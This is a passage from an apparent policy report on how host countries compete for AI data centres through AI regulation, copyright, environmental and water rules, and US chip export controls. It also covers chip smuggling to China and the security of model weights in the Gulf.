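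The bill is behind schedule. In July, Rahmat Lim & Partners expected it to reach parliament within the year, but The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported in October that the government would introduce it in early 2027. No minister or company seems to have publicly linked the delay to a rival host, though competition could be behind it. CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* reports that law firms asked for harsher penalties and clearer thresholds during the consultation, so the final bill could be stricter than the July proposal.

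The bill may not cover everything that happens in a Malaysian data centre. It would apply to AI systems designed, developed or used in Malaysia. If a developer's engineers work in San Francisco and its chips run in the Malaysian state of Johor, it is unclear whether it is developing its model in Malaysia. Access Partnership's *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026) notes more generally that foreign companies' duties will depend on how the final text defines terms such as "deployer" and "high-risk".

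### Argentina's promise not to regulate

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2026 that "we are not going to regulate artificial intelligence," according to ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026). He presents this as an advantage over the European Union and the growing number of American states that have adopted AI rules. He also wants to cut corporate tax from 25 percent to 15 percent for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries, though the Senate had not yet approved the measure at the beginning of November.

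Argentina's offer comes with few conditions, and companies would not have to reserve computing capacity for Argentine users or disclose their energy and water use. Brazil had already set conditions on both capacity and water, so Argentina is asking for less. There is no direct evidence that it left these conditions out to undercut Brazil. iProfesional's *Regimen para data centers en Argentina genero polémica y preocupa a ambientalistas* (2026) adds that the scheme would give data centres priority access to strategic resources, which worries environmental groups.

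Argentina is the clearest case of a government using light AI regulation to attract investment, because President Milei openly links the two. But he has not repealed an AI safety law, since Argentina had no general one. He has also cut regulation across the economy since taking office in 2023, and would probably oppose AI rules even if no data centre depended on it.

The promise may not be worth much to a developer. Milei's term ends in December 2027, and a data centre usually takes two to three years to open, so a site approved today would probably open during the next presidential term. A new government could then regulate the developer, which would no longer be able to leave.

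So far the results are modest. ABC News reports that Argentina lags behind its neighbours in the race to become a regional hub. Green Capital, a Polish renewable energy company, plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia but has not found a customer. Its head of international development praised the region in general terms and pointed to fights over grid access in the United States and Europe. An official in Neuquén, a province with large gas reserves, likewise thinks energy shortages elsewhere have drawn investors' attention. If they are right, cheap power and empty land are helping Argentina's bid more than its lack of AI rules.

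### Why the location of the chips rarely decides which safety law applies

The main AI safety laws apply based on who the developer is or where it sells, so training a model in Argentina does not exempt a developer from them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A Californian company has these duties wherever its chips are.

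The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. The EU's security rules can therefore apply to a data centre in the Gulf. CyberPeace attributes the law's reach to the size of the European market, which leads companies far outside Europe to comply. Malaysia's bill would similarly cover systems used by organisations established in Malaysia, regardless of where the hardware is, but a developer would lose much less by giving up the Malaysian market.

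This is the California effect described earlier, and it weakens the race to the bottom. A developer that sells worldwide still has to meet the European and Californian safety laws, so a host that drops its own general safety law gains little and does less harm. In the example of two hosts, both p and the harm from a lower standard would be small.

The two laws leave gaps, however. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own use may never put it on the European market. A company with no European customers and no ties to California may be outside both laws. A customer who secretly trains a dangerous model on rented chips is unlikely to report it, and the data centre's operator and the host government may be the only ones able to notice.

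### What a host could still require

A host could make operators tell a regulator when a customer starts a very large training run. Even a mid-sized site could handle such a run. A 100-megawatt data centre has room for about 55,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip performs 10^15 useful calculations a second, the site performs 5.5 × 10^19 a second and passes California's threshold of 10^26 calculations in 21 days. Operators can notice such a run from how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, without reading the customer's data.

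A host government could also require operators to verify their customers' identities, report break-ins, admit inspectors and be able to cut off a customer on a regulator's order. These duties need not delay the opening if the government settles them during construction.

Singapore is tightening some of its rules. Its parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 (Lee 2026, *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*). The law will require a licence for data centres with at least 10 megawatts of computing equipment and for cloud companies that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. Licence holders must protect their sites physically and against cyberattacks, plan for disasters, and report cybersecurity incidents and service disruptions. The regulator can fine a company that fails to meet the security or continuity requirements up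 to S$1 million or 10 percent of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

The law is meant to keep banks, hospitals and other services running, so it does not deal with what an AI model can do. According to MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry, the 10-megawatt rule covers only data centres that serve customers unrelated to the operator. An AI developer that ran its own site purely to train its own models would not need a licence under this rule, though it would need a separate one for energy efficiency. In a data centre that rents out space, the rules also exclude customer-owned equipment that the operator does not control.

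Two members of Singapore's parliament asked whether the stricter rules in its digital infrastructure bill would drive companies to regional rivals. Tan Kiat How, the minister who answered, said that clear rules give businesses certainty and that "we are not seeking to attract every megawatt" of capacity. All the members supported the bill. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) likewise presents the law as helping long-term investment. A country with less demand for its sites might find it harder to make that argument.

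### Data embassies

Some host governments offer to set aside part of their own law for data embassies, which hold one country's data on another country's territory but under the first country's law. Estonia arranged the first one in Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of essential government records safe in case of an attack or disaster at home.

Gulf governments have turned the idea into an offer to investors. Under a 2018 decree in Bahrain, data that foreign customers store in the country's data centres can remain subject to their home law. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator went further in April 2025 with a draft Global AI Hub Law, which describes three arrangements:

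- A foreign government runs a data centre for its own use under its own law, with immunities set by treaty.
- A private operator runs a data centre under a foreign country's law, by agreement between the two governments.
- A Saudi provider hosts a customer's data under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi government has approved.

India's finance minister promised in the 2023 budget to help foreign governments set up data embassies in GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat.

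Saudi Arabia and Bahrain are clearly trying, in part, to attract foreign business. The Saudi draft came seven years after Bahrain acted, so it is unlikely to be a direct response. A German customer's data would still have roughly the legal protection it has in Germany, which may well be stronger than what the host offers its own citizens.

If a foreign government's data centre in Saudi Arabia has immunity, Saudi officials may not be able to enter it to count chips or investigate an accident, which is a problem for AI safety. The foreign government could inspect it, but its inspectors are far away. The two governments can solve this by writing inspection rights into their agreement, which is easier before the data centre opens.

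### Copyright exceptions

The location of the chips can matter a great deal for copyright. Training a model involves copying text and images, and a court usually applies the law of the country where the copying took place. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over an image-generating model, but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. A country that allows copying for training therefore offers developers a real advantage.

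Since 2021, Singapore's Copyright Act has permitted copying for computer analysis, including commercial AI training, as long as the developer has lawful access to the works. Singapore was still refusing new data centres when the law passed, so the exception can't have been meant to attract them, though it may have been meant to attract AI companies.

Australia's refusal to create a copyright exception did not end investment in data centres, although the technology industry had directly linked the two. In July 2025 Scott Farquhar, who chaired the country's technology industry association, argued that changing copyright law could unlock billions of dollars of foreign investment. The government ruled out an exception in October. Less than two months later, OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC announced plans for a data centre in Sydney worth about A$7 billion. The plans were not binding,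 and copyright may have mattered little to the companies' decision because the site may have been meant to run models, not train them.

India has also resisted matching Singapore's offer. In December 2025 a government committee proposed that AI developers be allowed to train on copyrighted works but have to pay royalties. Nasscom, the industry association that later helped to simplify the tax holiday, had wanted an exception without payment, as in Singapore.

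The EU also limits what a developer can gain from a host with lenient copyright rules. Companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to the AI Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place. It is still unclear how far European authorities can enforce this against copying done abroad.

### Environmental clearance in India

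India's environmental rules for new projects date from 2006 and have no category for data centres. On 6 August 2026 the environment ministry told parliament that AI data centres do not "per se" need environmental clearance, ThePrint reported. They may need it as buildings, and IANS's *Large AI data centres require environmental clearance* (2026) puts the threshold at 20,000 square metres of built-up area. It adds that officials reviewing a project consider the supply of fresh water and plans for recycling. Data centres that pump groundwater must also follow national guidelines, according to NDTV's *In Parliament, Centre Lists Water Usage, Environmental Norms For Data Centres*.

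Floor area is a poor measure of a data centre's effect on its surroundings. AI racks draw far more power than ordinary ones, so two buildings of the same size can need very different amounts of electricity and cooling. Sudha Murty, a member of the upper house, asked whether the government would introduce separate standards for data centres. According to The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres* (2026), the ministry's answer implied that it has no such plan.

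On 18 April 2026, for example, a state authority cleared two data-centre parks for Google's project around Visakhapatnam, both belonging to Google's partner Adani. The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre* reports that the authority put them in a category that requires neither an environmental impact assessment nor a public consultation. A critic quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Vizag Google data centre faces strong dissent* said the clearance took nine days. Officials laid the foundation stone at one of the sites ten days after the clearance, going by the date in Mongabay India's *India bets on data centres even as water energy use concerns mount* (2026).

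Human Rights Forum, a campaign group, calls the two applications identical templates that the authority approved without meaningful scrutiny. It puts their combined demand on the grid at 1,626 megawatts. The two parks are to use about 500,000 litres of water a day, which at full power is roughly 0.013 litres per kilowatt-hour, whereas data centres that cool by evaporating water often use a litre or more. Either the sites will use hardly any water for cooling, which is possible with the right equipment, or the figure is incomplete, and an impact assessment would normally establish which.

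India never had a rule for data centres, so it did not loosen one here. The ministry did not cite investment as its reason for leaving things as they are, and no rival had just made a similar change. But Andhra Pradesh had a strong motive to choose the quick route, since a six-month delay would cost a gigawatt-scale site about $3.5 billion in the Carnegie model. India also has no national data-centre policy with uniform benchmarks, as Mongabay India points out, so states are free to compete on how fast they approve projects.

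More scrutiny doesn't always drive a project away. Google planned to use water to cool a data centre in Uruguay, switched to air cooling after public objections during a drought, and then went ahead with construction.

### Water and power in Southeast Asia

Singapore's freeze on new data centres in 2019 gave neighbouring Johor a chance to attract developers. *Powering data centers in emerging markets* (Cornell, 2026), a study supported by an energy company, describes how Johor drew them with lower electricity prices, plenty of land and simpler permits. It reports that the state's capacity grew from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 1.6 gigawatts. The later figure probably includes sites still under construction. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from the regional economic research office AMRO, counts 12 existing data centres in Johor with about 397 megawatts, and another 28 to come with about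 899 megawatts.

Singapore did not lower its strict standards to win back projects from Johor, which had profited from looser limits, and Johor soon began to tighten its own. According to a November 2024 headline cited by Cornell, Johor had rejected nearly a third of 14 applications in order to protect its water and power. A year later it stopped approving data centres in the lowest two of the industry's four reliability tiers, again because of water. The tiers measure how well a site copes with equipment failures, so they are only a rough guide to its water use.

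Malaysia's national government has added its own measures. In July 2025, a new electricity price structure moved large data centres into a more expensive category, which analysts expected to raise their power costs by 10 to 14 percent. The Carnegie model suggests this is a small burden. Scaling down its result for a doubled electricity price gives a loss of $44–62 million for a 100-megawatt site, no more than the loss from a delay of about a month. Since February 2026, Malaysia has also applied a green rating tool to all registered data-centre projects. The tool measures energy and water efficiency, among other things, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia new data centre framework and GBI tool* (2025).

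Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament in February 2026 that Malaysia had also limited approvals for data centres unrelated to AI over the previous one to two years. W.Media's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers* (2026) quotes him as saying that a project with benefits for advanced technology and AI is "easily approved". Anwar gave water and electricity use as the reason for the limits, but *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns* (Amin, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged that AI data centres need a lot of both. The policy therefore restricts ordinary data centres while fast-tracking AI ones, which makes more sense as an attempt to get the most valuable investment from a limited supply of power than as environmental protection.

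Singapore has meanwhile tightened its efficiency requirements. The usual measure, power usage effectiveness, is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, so a perfect score is 1. Lee reports that the projects Singapore selected in 2023 had to reach 1.3, and the four it selected in August 2026, totalling 200 megawatts, had to reach 1.25. For 100 megawatts of computing, the change cuts total demand from 130 to 125 megawatts. Both figures are within the normal range for AI data centres, but harder to reach in a hot climate, where cooling takes more energy.

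The Digital Infrastructure Bill will extend efficiency rules to existing sites with at least 3 megawatts of computing equipment, at a level the government has yet to set. The ministry made some concessions to the industry during the consultation. It agreed not to impose efficiency rules for servers at first, after operators objected that the servers often belong to their customers, and it promised older sites time to adapt. Operators will still have to report ownership changes of 5 percent or more, although several wanted a higher threshold. The published replies do not mention competition from other countries.

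AMRO does not expect Singapore's return to the market to take many projects from Johor, because Singapore's sustainability conditions make less economic sense for hyperscalers than for some smaller operators. This suggests that strict conditions drive away some very large projects. The government seems willing to accept that, because Singapore could not power all of them anyway.

Thailand has also tightened its rules, according to Lee, freezing approvals for new data-centre projects in 2026 while it developed national standards. Thailand, Singapore and Johor have all become more selective, whereas in a race to the bottom Thailand would have tried to take the projects that the other two turned down. They mostly cite local reasons, such as water and electricity. Shortages of either soon affect a government's own voters, so it has good reason to act even if a neighbour does not. Projects that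 these governments refuse may still go to places with more spare power or weaker rules.

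## How United States chip licences constrain host countries

Malaysia can decide how much water a data centre uses, but it cannot decide alone which chips the centre installs, because American export law determines who may buy them. That law also affects what a host government stands to lose if chips on its territory reach someone barred from having them. Washington has changed its policy repeatedly since January 2025, so hosts' reasons to police chips have changed from year to year.

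### What a licence covers

A licence is permission from BIS for a particular sale or shipment. American law covers an advanced AI chip wherever it is, even if it was made in Taiwan, because the factory relies on American technology. Sending the chip out of the United States is an export, sending it on from Singapore to Malaysia is a re-export, and transferring it from one Malaysian company to another is an in-country transfer. Any of these can need a licence. A company that proceeds without a required licence risks prosecution, a fine or a place on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that cannot receive controlled goods without permission. A data-centre operator on that list would struggle to replace its chips when they became outdated.

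Under the rules in force since November 2026, BIS examines four things:

| What BIS examines | Example of a transaction that needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Destination | A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor buys chips |
| Buyer | The buyer is on the Entity List |
| Parent company | The buyer is in Singapore, but its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China |
| End use | The chips will go into a data centre that rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies |

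The parent-company test comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and took effect that November. It applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in any of the more than 20 countries, including China, that are under an American arms embargo.

The end-use test is new. BIS used to treat renting a chip differently from buying one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS repeated this view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia, although bans on helping weapons programmes and foreign militaries still applied.

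These duties fall on sellers, operators and anyone else who passes the chips on. A host government has no duty under American export law to search containers or check who rents a server, so Washington has to use rewards or threats to get it to do so.

### A quota for each country

In its last days, the Biden administration tried offering rewards through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Eighteen close allies were to face few limits, while embargoed countries could expect refusals. Most other countries, including India, Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states, were to have a quota that would last until the end of 2027.

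BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The standard quota of 790 million TPP was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Most of the governments Leicht looked at in 2025 were planning for two to ten times as many.

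A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim as giving the best chips to companies and destinations that accept certain safety and security measures. Data-centre operators could also apply for their own authorisation. Chips for an authorised operator did not count against the host country's quota, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*.

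The quota gave hosts a direct reason to stop smuggling. Every chip that BIS licensed for Malaysia would have counted against Malaysia's quota, even if someone later moved it to China, so Malaysia would have lost capacity that it wanted for itself. In the earlier example of two hosts, such a quota makes a host bear some of the harm that would otherwise fall abroad. The incentive did not cover orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, which needed no licence and did not count against the quota. The quota also limited honest hosts as tightly as careless ones, unless they signed an agreement.

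This was never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

### A year of doubt over Chinese subsidiaries

The May 2025 announcement removed the quotas, which ended both the reward for signing an agreement and the automatic penalty of losing chips. It also caused confusion about the parent-company test. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved that test into the same paragraph as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some sellers asked whether the older test still applied. If it did not, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy chips that its parent could not.

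More than a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) stated that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries everywhere outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) concludes that sellers cannot rely on the buyer's location alone.

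Sources disagree about whether the rule had ever lapsed. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the agency was clarifying requirements "in place since 2023". Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the rollback of the Diffusion Rule made the matter ambiguous. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department itself had created the opening. BIS may well be right about the text of the regulation, but it left sellers uncertain for a year and so bears some responsibility for what they sold. Host governments could hardly have been expected to read the regulation more strictly than the sellers' own lawyers did.

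BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could keep using and servicing the chips until further notice, and it did not try to recover the chips. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". A host that had welcomed a Chinese subsidiary during that year therefore kept the data centre, and the guidance set no penalty for the host.

### The rule of November 2026

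On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that adds both the end-use test and a new destination test. It took effect on publication three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which an agency can put into effect before taking comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 19 January 2027.

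The end-use test applies to data centres in every country. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) to companies with parents in China or other embargoed countries. Sites count as one data centre if they share work over a network as a single system. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator that starts serving such customers after the chips arrive needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original purchase.

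Twelve million TPP is a low limit for a data centre. It equals about 760 H100s, or about 300 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which fill just over four racks. If each of those 300 chips performs 10^15 useful calculations a second, together they would take more than ten years to do the 10^26 calculations needed to train a recent leading language model. A 100-megawatt site with 55,000 chips would reach the limit by renting out about half a percent of them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see. Much the same chips can run a recommender or train a language model, so someone will have to check what the customer is using them for.

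Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case.

The destination test applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Exports to some other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE (which has negotiated its own terms with Washington), already needed licences. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five newly covered countries if the seller files reports. Microsoft can therefore bring chips to Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian operator there has to apply for one.

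The two tests have opposite effects on competition between hosts. A Chinese AI company that loses its servers in Johor cannot lawfully rent the same capacity in India, so no host can win such customers by being lenient, at least while operators obey the rules. The destination test favours hosts that are not on the list, such as India, where an Indian-owned data centre with no Chinese customers can receive chips without waiting for a licensing decision. A six-month licensing delay would cost a rival 100-megawatt project in Thailand about $353 million in value, by the Carnegie estimates. The exemption for American companies also gives the five countries a reason to prefer hyperscalers to their own firms.

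BIS also plans to watch for "countries that tolerate evasion". Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export-control system, and action against individual companies. This threat is aimed at governments, and the earlier example of two hosts gives a rough idea of the effect it could have. The project was worth 100 and lax enforcement cost the host only 2, so laxity was worthwhile if it raised the chance of winning by about one percentage point. If a lax host also faces a one-in-five chance that American sanctions will wipe out the project's value, its expected cost rises from 2 to 22, and laxity is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by 14 percentage points.

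BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule at the same time, including its unenforced control on model weights. Unless a chip licence sets conditions, it is mostly up to developers and hosts to protect weights in a foreign data centre.

### How many chips reached Chinese companies

The best-supported figures are for physical smuggling, and even these are imprecise. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than five times the lower end. Juniewicz found a $3 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records, but some of it could come from differences in how the two countries record goods in transit.

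Less is known about purchases through subsidiaries. NTD reported in June that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped while the question was open. The money involved in one disputed case suggests that the total could be in the hundreds of thousands. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) relays reports that an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with Chinese origins, helped to broker $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. A headline on the page of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links the same executive to more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. Epoch AI's cost figures imply roughly $55,000 of computing hardware for each Blackwell chip, so $12 billion would buy about 220,000 chips and $7 billion about 130,000.

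That calculation shows only the size of the orders, not who used the chips. Johnson writes only that some of them may have gone to China. Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed, and Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence of diversion on its own visits. If Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, much of the business may have been lawful.

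Remote rental could account for much of the Chinese use of US chips. The *New York Times* has reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, in a data centre in Johor (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Renting chips remotely does not require moving them across a border, so customs records would not reveal it.

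American prosecutions show that smuggling happens, but they involve few chips. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people over exports to China through Malaysia and Thailand, including about 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The next month it announced a guilty plea by a Texas businessman in a case involving at least $160 million of more advanced chips, some of which never left the country. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than one percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. Either investigators catch a very small share of smuggled chips, or the estimate is too high. A single large case could raise that share substantially, because smuggling is probably concentrated among a few big buyers.

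### What Malaysia and Singapore did

Malaysia introduced its own control on American AI chips in July 2025. Anyone exporting the chips from Malaysia or moving them through the country now needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act, a 2010 law on goods with military uses. The trade ministry said it was closing a gap while it considered adding the chips to the law's permanent list. A company must also give the authorities 30 days' notice if it has reason to suspect that an unlisted item will be misused.

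Malaysia's export permit applies only to chips that leave the country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor doesn't need one because the chips stay in Malaysia, so the rule targets smuggling and leaves the rental business alone. American law also allowed such rentals, so it is hard to call Malaysia lax for not restricting them.

In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors used ordinary criminal law to charge three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. K. Shanmugam, then the law minister, said that the cases involved servers worth about $390 million, that these had gone on to Malaysia, and that investigators did not yet know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Singapore does not treat a breach of another country's export rules as a crime in itself, so the prosecutors had to allege that the suppliers were deceived. They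 could not bring the same charge against a company that openly rents chips to a Chinese customer.

After the US rule of November 2026, one Malaysian contractor's shares fell by as much as 19 percent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the next day that data-centre operators should comply. He also wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and what they meant for services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry planned to notify 117 approved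 data-centre projects once Washington officially informed it.

A Malaysian deputy minister told parliament on 19 November that the government would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Tan reports that by 24 November officials were preparing an advisory for data-centre operators, after Washington had taken action against entities in Malaysia.

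On 1 December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The practical effect is unclear. Malaysia cannot license American chips for a Chinese-owned data centre, but it can decline to investigate Chinese investors on Washington's behalf, which BIS might regard as tolerating evasion.

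Singapore reacted more guardedly. Two ministries said they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

### Was weak enforcement a bid for business?

Malaysia had a motive to overlook breaches of US chip controls. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and some of its projects depend on demand from Chinese firms (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). In the Carnegie model, an operator that gets a fifth of its revenue from Chinese customers could lose roughly a third of its site's value if it cannot replace them.

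But most of what Malaysia tolerated appears to have been lawful. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 allowed foreign companies to rent chips, and a host that banned this would have been stricter than the United States. The November rule has reopened the question, because BIS now makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster call these claims "contestable". Even if BIS is right, a Malaysian official in 2025 had good reason to think such rentals were legal.

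Smuggling is different, since American law plainly forbade it. Weak enforcement capacity could explain much of the failure to stop it. At the prices above, $3 billion of Blackwell chips would fill fewer than 800 racks, while Port Klang, Malaysia's largest port, handles more than 14 million standard containers a year. Customs officers also have to recognise controlled chips inside servers with false paperwork. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer to help across Southeast Asia and Australia.

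Malaysia introduced a permit requirement in July 2025, about ten days after Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. A government can write such a rule in a few weeks, so lack of capacity does not explain why Malaysia had none before then. The timing suggests that Malaysia could have acted sooner but waited until delay became riskier. It may have delayed partly to keep Chinese business, but officials may equally have seen no reason to enforce another country's law without getting anything in return.

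There is no good evidence that Malaysia held back because it feared losing projects to Thailand or Indonesia, as a race to the bottom requires. Its known moves follow pressure from Washington. A better test will come after 17 February 2027. If Malaysian operators keep serving large Chinese customers without American licences after that date and the government does nothing, its inaction will be hard to excuse by pointing to the law at the time or to ignorance.

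### Whether American reversals teach hosts to lobby

Building an inspection service takes years, but the American rules have often changed within months. A host might sensibly conclude that diplomacy and lobbying in Washington would help it more than trained customs officers. BIS dropped the quotas before they took effect, and two other reversals also support this view.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. This Affiliates Rule would have made it much harder for those companies to avoid the controls by using a new company name. Less than two months later, BIS suspended the rule for a year in response to trade talks with China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025; Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). BIS has since extended the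 suspension to 10 January 2027, according to a list of related notices in PRIA's *Federal Inmate Loses Export Privileges From Prison Cell*.

The second reversal concerned China itself. In January 2026 BIS began to consider case by case applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, nearly all of which it had previously refused. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include a cap on each seller's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume it ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Washington can reasonably prefer licensed sales to undetected smuggling, but a Malaysian minister may find it hard to explain at home why the country should turn away Chinese customers for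 chips that American companies can sell to China directly.

Reversals weaken a threat. In the example of two hosts, a one-in-five chance of losing everything raised the advantage needed to make laxity worthwhile to 14 percentage points. If the host thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington will drop the matter in the next trade deal, the chance of losing everything falls to one in ten and the advantage needed to about 7 points.

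The November list also gave hosts little sign that their own efforts count. Malaysia had introduced a permit and Singapore had prosecuted, yet both are on the list with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS may have judged that the two countries carry more risk because they handle more chips. Even so, the new destination test exempts only American companies, and a host cannot earn an exemption for its own firms by inspecting more data centres.

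Host countries cannot easily tell which US officials they need to persuade. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. A government that had focused on lobbying the Commerce Department might not have reached the officials who shaped the rule.

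The first good reply to the objection is that the general direction of policy has been steadier than the individual rules. Morrison Foerster see a long-term trend towards wider controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", and BIS maintains that the parent-company test has applied continuously since 2023. A host that began recording chip buyers' parent companies in 2023 would have found the records useful under every later policy, including the one that BIS never enforced.

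The second reply is that lobbying works better for a government that already has some controls in place. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that Malaysian companies want clearer guidance and help with the licensing requirements. BIS decides case by case, so an applicant whose government inspects data centres and knows who rents the chips should have a better chance than one whose government does not. It is not yet known whether BIS gives hosts credit for such controls, because the first decisions under the new rule are only now falling due. If it does not, there is a much stronger case for jointly agreed licensing tiers, in which a country's own controls would determine its access to chips.

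## Protecting chips and AI models in the Gulf and elsewhere

The United Arab Emirates has in effect negotiated its own licensing tier. Between 2023 and early 2026 its main AI company, G42, gave up Chinese suppliers and accepted American monitoring, and in July 2026 the US government let it buy advanced chips without a licence. Whether this has made the chips and models in Abu Dhabi safer depends on the threat and on which of G42's promises are still binding.

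### What a host has to guard against

A model's weights may be both the most valuable thing in an AI data centre and the easiest to carry away. The American research organisation RAND estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, which would fit on a few disks. A thief who has the weights and some rented chips can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND also reported that at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

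Hackers can try to copy a model's weights over a network, and an employee with access may be able to copy them without hacking. Foreign intelligence services can also bribe or threaten guards, technicians and contractors.

The host government is a harder problem because it can lawfully order an operator to open the building or hand over data. In Abu Dhabi the operator and the state also overlap. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser (TNW, *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*).

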